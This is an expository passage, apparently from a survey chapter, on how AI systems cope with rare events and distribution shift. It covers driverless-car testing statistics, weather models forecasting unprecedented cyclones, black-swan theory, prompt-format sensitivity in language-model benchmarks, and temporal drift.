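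Retrieval was more promising than making the model larger. When Kandpal and colleagues put a Wikipedia passage containing the answer into the prompt, accuracy was no longer lower for rare facts. When a simple search program chose three passages instead, accuracy rose at every frequency, and most for rare facts. Some dependence on frequency remained because the program was somewhat less likely to find the right passage for a rare fact. But when it did find a passage containing the answer, the model no longer needed to have memorised that answer from many documents.

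## Rare events and situations nobody trained for

Researchers found a relation between how often a concept appears in the training data and how accurate models are on it. This relation is hard to apply to rare events because they often combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down, and it is unclear what to count. Rare objects are easier to handle when they have names. Researchers can count the pictures of a rare bird in the training data, for example, and developers can collect more of them.

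Combinations of rare conditions are much rarer than the conditions themselves. One road junction in a thousand might have a dead traffic light, one in a thousand a fallen tree, and one in a thousand a procession crossing it. If these conditions are independent, all three occur together at one junction in a billion. A dataset of a million junctions would then contain about a thousand examples of each condition and almost certainly none of all three together. Real conditions are often not independent, however. A storm can bring down trees and cut the power, so fallen trees and dead traffic lights occur together far more often than this calculation suggests.

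Wiedemer and colleagues found that CLIP recognises new pairs of familiar objects fairly well. But events unfold over time and require decisions, so a system that recognises every object in a scene may still do the wrong thing.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

Average accuracy says little about failures this rare, and measuring them directly takes a very large number of trials. Suppose that a system fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

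(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the system fails at most about three times in a thousand.

Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸), according to an account of the report in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety.

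Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND estimated it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, and the company Mobileye estimated 30 billion to show a 99.9% improvement. The paper criticizes both calculations for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when fatal crashes are few. This objection matters more for Mobileye's estimate. At the human death rate above, a fleet that is 20% safer would still have about 44 deaths in 5 billion miles, enough for the Gaussian to be a fair approximation. A fleet that is 99.9% safer would average about a third of a death per 30 billion miles, which is too few for the approximation to hold.

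Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in a mailing-list discussion (Jones 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*), defends RAND's conclusion but points out that it also assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A software update changes the system, and expansion to a new city changes its use. The bound therefore holds only without a distribution shift, and miles driven in sunny cities provide little evidence about safety in snow.

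Developers can learn faster from less serious events. If a kind of crash is a hundred times as common as a fatal one, they need only a hundredth of the miles to measure its rate. But to infer the death rate from minor crashes, they must know the ratio between the two, and a ratio taken from human drivers may not hold for a machine that makes different mistakes.

### Driverless taxis in unusual situations

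Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published crash rates below those of human drivers. But its cars have failed to stop for school buses, and some stopped in the streets during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

A stopped school bus is not a rare or unforeseen event, since American traffic law has a rule for it. A fleet can break that rule and still have a low crash rate, because most cars that illegally pass a school bus hit nobody. If its cars met a stopped bus once every 10,000 miles and wrongly passed one in ten, the fleet would break the rule 1,000 times in 100 million miles. Even if one in a thousand of these violations injured a child, the crash statistics would include only one such injury.

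The power cut is closer to a rare event with familiar parts. A single dead traffic light is an ordinary fault, but a power cut can put out many lights at once and change how everyone drives. The 3/n bound also assumes independent trials, and during a power cut, cars running the same software may all fail for the same reason. Millions of uneventful miles on other days are therefore weak evidence about how the fleet will cope with one.

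Neither case tests pretraining alone, because driverless cars also depend on driving data, maps and rules that engineers write. When a car passes a school bus, it may have failed to detect the bus, failed to detect its flashing lights, or detected both and taken the wrong action. More varied images could help with the first two errors but would not necessarily correct the third.

### Predicting what other road users will do

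Tests on recorded traffic can separate some of these causes. Trajectory prediction models take a map and the recent movements of road users, and predict where some of them will go next. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on about 45,000 recorded scenes from a public Waymo dataset. It did not test the software that drives Waymo's taxis.

For each test, the researchers trained the models on most of the scenes and held out an unusual part:

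- *Bystanders*: the 15% of scenes with the most road users who do not affect the car's behaviour. The researchers removed these bystanders from the test scenes, which ideally should not change the prediction for the car.
- *Risk*: the 15% of scenes with the highest score for safety relevance, for example because several vehicles' paths cross the car's own.
- *Roads*: groups of scenes whose road layouts differ most clearly from the rest. Most were simple, straight roads with few crossings.

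Each model made six predictions per scene. The table shows how much farther the best predicted end point was from the true one in held-out scenes than in familiar ones. The last column gives the share of predictions that came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path, in familiar and in risky scenes.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Error growth, bystanders (%) | Error growth, risk (%) | Error growth, roads (%) | Predicted collisions, familiar → risky (%) |
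|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 1.5 | 27 | 21 | 37 | 2.2 → 3.2 |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 | 23 | 8 | 17 | 6.4 → 7.8 |
| Wayformer | 15.1 | 21 | 11 | 8 | 5.2 → 6.6 |
| MTR | 27.2 | 21 | 11 | 8 | 5.5 → 7.0 |

When the researchers instead split the scenes at random, the average error changed by less than 1%, so the growth comes from the choice of scenes. Some held-out scenes may be harder to predict. A fifth, very simple model that received only the car's own past movement gives a rough check. Its error grew by 12% in the bystander test, so difficulty could explain about half of the other models' increase in error there. In the risk test, its error grew by only 3%. On the unfamiliar roads, its error fell by 5%, so the more capable models did worse on roads that were, if anything, easier to predict.

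AutoBot, the smallest model, lost a larger proportion of its accuracy than the larger models did. But it had the fewest predicted collisions, even in risky scenes, so the larger models were not safer by every measure. The four models differ in design, and Navarro and colleagues trained each only once per test, so the results do not isolate the effect of size. The study used 45,000 scenes and did not test the effect of hundreds of times as much driving data.

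The held-out scenes are unusual but not extremely rare, since two of the tests used scenes in the top 15% on some measure. LongComp, another benchmark that Navarro and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing rare events made of familiar parts. It separates what the car is doing from what the surrounding traffic is doing, and tests models on new combinations of the two.

Multimodal language models might handle some of these combinations better, because their training also included text about floods, parades and hand signals. But they tend to give the usual answer, as they did with the altered animals and logos, and that would be dangerous in a scene that differs from the ordinary in one important detail. Researchers have begun to build benchmarks for this use, including nuReasoning (2026), which tests reasoning about rare driving scenes.

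### Weather models that never trained on a strong cyclone

With weather records, researchers can remove one kind of event completely and train again, which driving data rarely allow. AI weather models learn from past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use each prediction as the starting point for the next. On average they match or beat the best physics-based forecasts. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether such a model can forecast a storm stronger than any it trained on. They call such a storm a *gray swan*, an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example.

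The researchers used the model FourCastNet and data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In these data, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above, and a pressure below 970 hPa to Category 5, the strongest. The researchers prepared five training sets and trained five models on each, from different random starting points.

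| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter of the samples, but none with a strong cyclone | About the same |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter | Far too weak |
| None in the Western Pacific | Such samples from that basin | Much better there than with no strong cyclones at all |
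| None in the North Atlantic | Such samples from that basin | Much better there than with no strong cyclones at all |

The second training set is as large as the third and has the same mix of seasons, so the models trained without strong cyclones cannot have failed because they had fewer samples.

The test consisted of 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. For each storm, the researchers ran every model from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts per training set. One of the storms was Hurricane Lee of 2023, whose winds increased by 85 miles an hour within a day. Almost all forecasts from models trained on the full or randomly reduced sets reached Category 5, although about a day late. When the training data contained no strong cyclones, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first, and its predicted pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

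The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began while the cyclone was still weak, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted some strengthening on the first day. The strengthening then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the limit of their training data. The typical forecast fell barely below 980 hPa, slightly beyond that limit but less than half the way to Category 5. When a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any in training, these models predicted that it would weaken. A user would have received a forecast of a moderate storm, with no sign that it was wrong.

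The problem did not show up in ordinary measures. The three globally trained versions in the top rows of the table were similarly accurate on global and tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. A weather service that compared the models only on these measures would have had no reason to choose one that could forecast a Category 5 cyclone over one that could not.

The result for single ocean basins is more encouraging. Models trained without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific predicted strengthening for all 13 test storms there, and did about as well as the full models on 3 of them. This is some evidence that they learned how strong cyclones develop in general, although their inputs implicitly reveal the location. Their remaining disadvantage may come from training on fewer strong storms, since about half of the removed samples came from the Western Pacific.

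The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help, probably because they get their energy differently. Heat from condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, while storms at higher latitudes draw their energy mainly from the contrast between warm and cold air. CLIP likewise needed drawings among its training images to do well on drawings.

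Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

where r is the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, Z the height of a surface of equal pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a term for the Earth's rotation. The real storms satisfied the equation, but within about 200 kilometres of the centre the forecasts did not, whether or not the training data contained strong cyclones. The full models could therefore forecast a Category 5 storm without reproducing this balance, and teaching the other models the balance might not have cured their failure.

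The experiment gives strong evidence about FourCastNet and weaker evidence about other models. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because newer models cost much more to train, and they expect the same limit to apply to any model that learns in the same way. They leave open whether models might extrapolate more easily from weaker examples to other extremes, such as heat waves.

### An unprecedented storm that models did forecast

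In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai and caused insured losses of about 3 billion dollars. It dropped 60 mm of rain in twelve hours, averaged over an area 100 kilometres across. The highest such total there in the training data of three AI weather models was 33 mm, but two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) investigated how they did this.

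*Extrapolation* means learning about a strong event from weaker ones in the same place, while *translocation* means learning about it from equally strong ones elsewhere. The Dubai storm was unprecedented in its region, but the training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more.

To see which mechanism GraphCast used, the researchers fine-tuned it on altered data. They capped rainfall at 30 mm per twelve hours in all similar storms outside Dubai and left Dubai's records unchanged. The model's rainfall forecast for the Dubai storm fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns well and its global accuracy hardly changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that GraphCast had relied on what it learned from storms elsewhere.

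The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment is harder to interpret than the one on cyclones, because capping also teaches the model that storms of this type never bring more than 30 mm. That could itself suppress an ability to extrapolate. Removing the strong storms and retraining from scratch would settle the matter, but the researchers found this too expensive for GraphCast.

GraphCast underestimated extreme rain even when its training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm. For five storms of 2020 to 2023 that brought more than 90 mm in twelve hours, its five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm. The third model, FuXi, predicted less than 33 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the underestimation to blurring. Networks learn large patterns more easily than small ones, and if a model predicts intense rain in slightly the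 wrong place, the usual error measure penalises it both for the rain it predicted and for the rain it missed. A smoother forecast scores better on average, and adding more storms to the training data would not by itself remove this incentive.

### Newer models and the choice of measure

The latest AI weather models produce many possible forecasts instead of one, so their training favors blurred forecasts less. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of these models with the physics-based ensemble from ECMWF, the European weather centre, on 178 tropical cyclones. On the 41 storms of 2025 that they could score for location, the AI model FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the physics-based system did in about 90% of cases. The AI models' advantage was also larger near cyclones than over the whole globe, which suggests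 that their skill isn't limited to ordinary weather.

The models still had trouble predicting cyclone strength. Developers had first trained two of them, FGN and a version of GenCast, on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, and then fine-tuned them on more recent operational data. Both still underestimated peak winds compared with the operational data, while the physics-based system came closer. Chalumeau and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the pretraining data still influenced the models. These results do not contradict the experiment on FourCastNet, because the new models had trained on strong cyclones.

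A cyclone's path depends mainly on large-scale winds that are not rare, so good path forecasts are weaker evidence that a model can handle rare events than they seem. But some paths are rare, such as those with sudden turns. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that, for storms from 2020 to 2024, the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted paths better than physics-based models overall but worse when storms turned suddenly, as Typhoon Khanun did in 2023.

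Adding the right data can correct a known weakness. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as ordinary weather data. Its developers report that it forecasts cyclone strength better than HAFS, a specialised regional model, even though it takes in much coarser data. This is a large practical improvement, but it came from better records of past cyclones, so it does not show that the model could forecast a cyclone stronger than any of those.

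### Black swans in an unchanging world

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that black swans can occur even in a world that does not change, if people misjudge how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Most discussions of rare events assume instead that the world changes and the training data fall behind. The paper's main example is the 2008 bankruptcy of the bank Lehman Brothers. It argues that only investors' perception of the bank changed in its last 72 hours. The example is not ideal, because a bank's survival depends on investors' trust, so their perception is part of the bank's situation.

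The formal argument compares three versions of a decision problem. The first is the real world, with its true probabilities and rewards. The second is the world as a person perceives it, where one function distorts the probabilities and another distorts the rewards. The third is the person's estimate of that perceived world, based on experience. An event is a black swan if it has a small but nonzero probability, the person treats it as impossible, and the person greatly underestimates the loss.

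Suppose a delivery company can send its robots along a shortcut that saves $1 per trip, but on one trip in 10,000 the robot causes an accident that costs $50,000. Accidents then cost an average of $5 per trip, so the shortcut loses $4 per trip on average. A company that treats the accident as impossible would use the shortcut because it expects to gain $1 per trip.

The central theorem of Lee and colleagues has two parts. As experience accumulates, the estimate approaches the perceived world, so that error disappears. The difference between the perceived and the real world does not. Under certain conditions it is at least proportional to

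[(R_max − R_bs) · ε_min − R_bs · ε_bs] · (R_max − R_bs) · C_bs / R_max²

where R_max is the largest possible loss, R_bs the loss at which black swans begin, ε_bs an upper limit on their probability, ε_min the smallest probability among them, and C_bs the least amount by which the person underestimates the loss. The number of observations does not appear in the formula. The conditions are fairly restrictive, though. Since ε_min cannot exceed ε_bs, the expression is positive only if R_bs is less than half of R_max, so it says nothing about a world in which only the very largest losses are black swans.

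Lee and colleagues claim that AI systems remain vulnerable to black swans no matter how large or scalable they are. Their theorem supports this if the distortion stays fixed. In the example, that would require the company to dismiss every accident, perhaps by recording each as a sensor fault. A million trips would then give it a very precise estimate of the 1-dollar gain, and a larger model would fit the same false records better.

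Broader data could change the distortion. If the company's model also trained on accident reports from other firms, it might no longer treat the accident as impossible. The theorem does not exclude this, because it takes the distortion as given. So the argument counts against relying on more parameters or more records of the same kind, but much less against using more varied sources. Even with broad data, training that minimises average error gives a catastrophe that appears once in a million examples about the same weight as any other example, unless developers choose to weight it more heavily.

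It is also uncertain how often people's misjudgements take this form. Lee and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, in which people pay 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss is only 10, so these people give the rare loss too much weight. The paper reports no experiment on a trained model.

In a follow-up, Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, define a robustness gap, the real value of the best policy minus the real value of the policy that looks best in the perceived world. They show that

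gap ≥ c − (δ + ε)

where c is the misjudgement of the chosen policy's value, δ limits how much better that policy looks than the truly best one, and ε limits the misjudgement of the best one. The company overestimates the shortcut by 5 dollars, the shortcut looks 1 dollar better than the ordinary route, and the company judges the ordinary route correctly. The gap is therefore at least 5 − 1 − 0 = 4 dollars per trip, which is exactly what the company loses.

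Jin and Lee conclude that black swans are inevitable in sufficiently complex systems. Their theorem shows only that in any world with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a distortion that leads to a disastrous choice, not that every real system has one. Their practical advice does not depend on the stronger claim. Because fixed tests contain only failures that someone has already imagined, they want developers to keep exposing systems to new and rare situations after deployment, in simulations or on a small scale where a failure does little harm. This could uncover some dangerous combinations early, but the people who design the simulations may overlook the same events as the people who built the system.

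## Language models when the same question is formatted differently

A prompt, the text a user gives a language model, can be unfamiliar even when its question is familiar. Prompts for the same multiple-choice question can differ in whether the options are labeled A to D or 1 to 4, the order of the options, whether a colon or a line break follows the word "Question", and the wording of the instructions. These changes alter the prompt but not the right answer, so they are covariate shifts. Early studies of pretrained text models changed the source of the reviews or passages, whereas changing the format leaves even the content the same.

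*Prompt-format sensitivity* is how much a model's score changes when the same question is laid out or worded differently. Outsiders rarely know how common each layout was in a model's training data, so they usually can't tell whether a format that lowers accuracy was rare in that data.

The usual measure is the *spread*, the highest minus the lowest accuracy over a set of equivalent formats p₁, p₂, …:

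spread = max acc(pᵢ) − min acc(pᵢ)

In an invented example, model A scores 70%, 66%, 62% and 55% with four layouts, and model B scores 64%, 65%, 63% and 62%. A's spread is 15 points and B's is 3. Their averages are almost equal, but someone who used only the first layout would conclude that A is better by 6 points, and someone who used only the last would conclude that B is better by 7.

Testing more formats can widen the spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats but cannot narrow it, and part of the spread is chance. With 1,000 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, ten equally good formats would show an average spread of about 4.5 points if their errors were independent. Chance contributes less in practice because the formats share the same questions.

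### Layouts and wordings in the models of 2023

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a grammar that generates prompt layouts a person might plausibly choose. The layouts differ in the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the separator after each label, the space between fields, and the numbering of options. The worked examples and their order stayed the same. The tests covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and six models: LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), and GPT-3.5.

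With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The spread remained substantial with larger models, more worked examples or instruction tuning.

The format also changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other model led by at least 2 points with another format in 14.1% of cases. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so evaluators could not solve the problem by agreeing on the best format.

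Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of the instructions instead. GPT-3.5 wrote paraphrases, and an annotator removed the faulty ones, which left about 240 per task for one benchmark and 175 for another. The main comparison covered 16 open models. To measure whether different wordings rank the models in the same order, Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's W:

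W = 12 · Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m² · (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of wordings, n the number of models, Rᵢ the sum of model i's ranks over all wordings, and R̄ the average of these sums. W is 1 if every wording ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that lacks a certain letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder tasks.

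W is better evidence than individual examples because it takes all the wordings into account, though chance as well as wording lowers it. In one example, a model ranked first with one wording and ninth with another. In another, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. But 240 wordings make almost 29,000 pairs, so the most extreme pair is bound to show a large difference, especially when each wording is tested on only 100 questions.

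### How much of the spread comes from scoring

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program does not accept. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on the harder tasks. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities the model assigned to the permitted answers, without letting it write a reply. If the model would naturally begin with "The correct option is", the probability of "B" as the first word may be a poor indicator of which option it would choose.

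In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, four of them open, on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. They scored the replies with the usual scoring programs and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% when Hua and colleagues compared answer probabilities. The standard deviation over the 12 templates was 28 points. With the judge it was only 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation.)

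The next table shows how similar the model rankings were across templates, measured by average rank correlation. Each row covers the same models under both kinds of scoring.

| Benchmark | Models | Customary scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

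With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so these figures are coarse. On MATH, the usual grading program recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. A judge is therefore unnecessary if the program accepts every correct form of an answer.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their evidence is strong for average scores on these benchmarks but weaker for individual questions. When people checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, all 12 templates led to the same verdict on only 73% of the questions. The share was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The models always produced their most probable next word, so random sampling does not explain the differences. One deviating template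 is enough to break unanimity, and gains on some questions offset losses on others, so the average can stay the same while individual answers change.

The judge is also a language model with its own prompt. On ARC-Challenge, replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge hardly changed the results, probably because comparing a reply with a known answer is easy. More open-ended judgements of quality may be less stable. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 judge prompts and found no feature of their wording that consistently made different judges agree more. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes another remedy for probability-based evaluation, scoring each option by its most probable paraphrase instead of only its original wording.

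### Changed names, numbers and irrelevant remarks

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made larger changes. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In separate sets, they made the problems harder by adding conditions, or added a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

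The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the 25 models. The two o1 models are early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
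| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names in the problems had little effect on average accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some models had trained on the original problems. They also suggested that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data instead of reasoning logically.

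The evidence on new names and numbers has not held up well. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), objected to the statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and analyzed the results with a statistical model that lets difficulty vary by problem. They found a significant change in only eight of the 20.

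The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues measured this by summing the base-10 logarithms of all whole numbers in a problem, so each extra digit adds about 1. After they corrected for this sum, only four of the eight changes remained significant. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.3% of its calculations right on the new problems, against 98.9% on GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues had therefore dismissed arithmetic as a cause, but over four calculations this difference lowers the chance of making no mistake from about 95.7% to 93.4%, which would explain over a quarter of that model's drop.

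Even the eight significant changes depended on the prompt. Długosz and colleagues tried four other formats, including worked examples with headings for the known and wanted quantities, and prompts that asked for a short program. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant in any of these formats. A non-significant change can still be real, and the rerun did not include OpenAI's models, such as o1.

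The irrelevant remarks caused much larger drops, which chance cannot explain. The best evidence on newer models is *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post that reports tests of GPT-4o and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. On all 945 usable problems, accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024. On 117 problems whose remarks GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant, accuracy dropped by only 0 to 2 points, and no drop was distinguishable from zero.

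The post concludes that models had reasonably treated ambiguous remarks as relevant. This is plausible for many problems, and GPT-4o's drop also disappeared, so better problems explain more of the change than better models do. But filtering with a language model may have removed the remarks that mislead language models. Two AI auditors also agreed poorly on which remarks were irrelevant, and 117 problems are too few to rule out a drop of several points. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every error from 2024. In one problem, o1-preview reduced the prices by 10% because they had been lower last year, although the question gave today's prices and asked what to pay now.

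### How sensitive newer models are

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the broadest measurement from 2026, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025 and are no longer the newest. The study altered prompts by introducing typos and other errors within words and in spacing; putting extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt; adding text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase; and having GPT-4o paraphrase them. In checks by people and a language model, 99.8% of the altered questions examined kept all the crucial information.

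The table shows how many percentage points the most harmful alteration of each kind cost, on average over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word errors | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

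Paraphrasing the questions hardly lowered most models' scores, which is consistent with Hua and colleagues' findings. The exception is GPT-5, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with as little reasoning as possible, so the result may not hold for its normal use. Word errors lowered every model's score by at least 6 points, but misspellings can make a question harder to read, and a change of layout should not.

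Romanou and colleagues argue that scale does not remove the problem. Results for the two Llama 3.1 models partly support this. The larger model loses about half as much as the smaller one from padding and about a third as much from added text, but it is still clearly sensitive to both. Its advantage on word errors is small. Step-by-step reasoning did not help much. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss across three kinds of word error from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

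The researchers also separated a model's sensitivity from the difficulty of the questions. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance over all questions and prompts is the sum of two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The second part, the variance within questions, is zero if the prompt's format never affects whether an answer is right. Suppose a model always gets 70% of the questions right and 10% wrong, and gets the other 20% right with half of the prompts. Its accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16. The variance within questions is 0.2 · 0.25 = 0.05, or 31% of the total. In the experiments, this share was more than 25% for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. These figures are upper limits on the effect of the format, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and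 could not separate that effect from random variation in the answers.

Wording may matter more in open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe a creature from another planet and scores how unusual the result is. One model averaged 5.16 with the standard wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five other wordings. But each average comes from only ten answers, and some of the wordings arguably change the task. For example, "alien world" may prompt stranger ideas than "a planet other than Earth".

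### Reading a single benchmark score

A lead of one or two points on a single prompt is weak evidence that one model is better than another. When Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models, a single alteration changed the order in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between nearly equal models, so it doesn't show that weak models often overtook strong ones. Much larger leads are usually reliable if the scoring accepts right answers in any form. Otherwise, even Gemma-2's 65-point range on ARC-Challenge could come mostly from the scoring.

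Readers can judge how much formatting affects a model's score only if evaluators report how they tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends publishing the exact prompt template, the generation settings, the item order, the number of prompt variants and the method for combining their scores. It notes that the same concern applies to safety tests, although the evidence so far comes from tests of ability.

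Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that a developer building a product around one fixed prompt should compare models by their scores on their best prompts, while someone who cares about robustness should compare performance across many prompts. In their tests on the simple language tasks, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5, an older Google model, when given the best instructions, but did worse on average because they failed with many wordings.

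## Language models as the world moves on from their training data

A language model can get a question in a familiar format wrong if the right answer changed after training. *Temporal drift* is the loss of performance as the world and the language change after the period of the training data. Facts such as which team Lionel Messi plays for go out of date, which is a concept shift. People also start using new words and writing about new topics, which is a covariate shift.

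A model can score lower on newer questions even when nothing relevant has changed. If a test appeared online before the model's *cutoff*, the date its training data end, the model may have memorised the answers. Memorisation inflates its score on the older questions, so the drop on later ones looks like drift.

### Predicting text from later years

In 2021, language models were commonly tested on text from the same years as their training data, which largely hid drift. GPT-3's web data, for example, covered 2016 to 2019, and several of its tests date from 2014 to 2017. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) instead trained models on text up to September 2017 and tested them on articles from 2018 and 2019. They compared these with models trained on equally large collections that included other articles from the test years.

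They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words.

| Text | Perplexity, training to 2017 | Perplexity, training includes 2018–2019 | Difference (%) | Share of the comparison model's data from 2018–2019 (%) |
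|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 22.45 | 21.11 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Scientific abstracts | 23.07 | 21.38 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Larger news collection | 21.33 | 18.38 | 16.0 | 34.8 |

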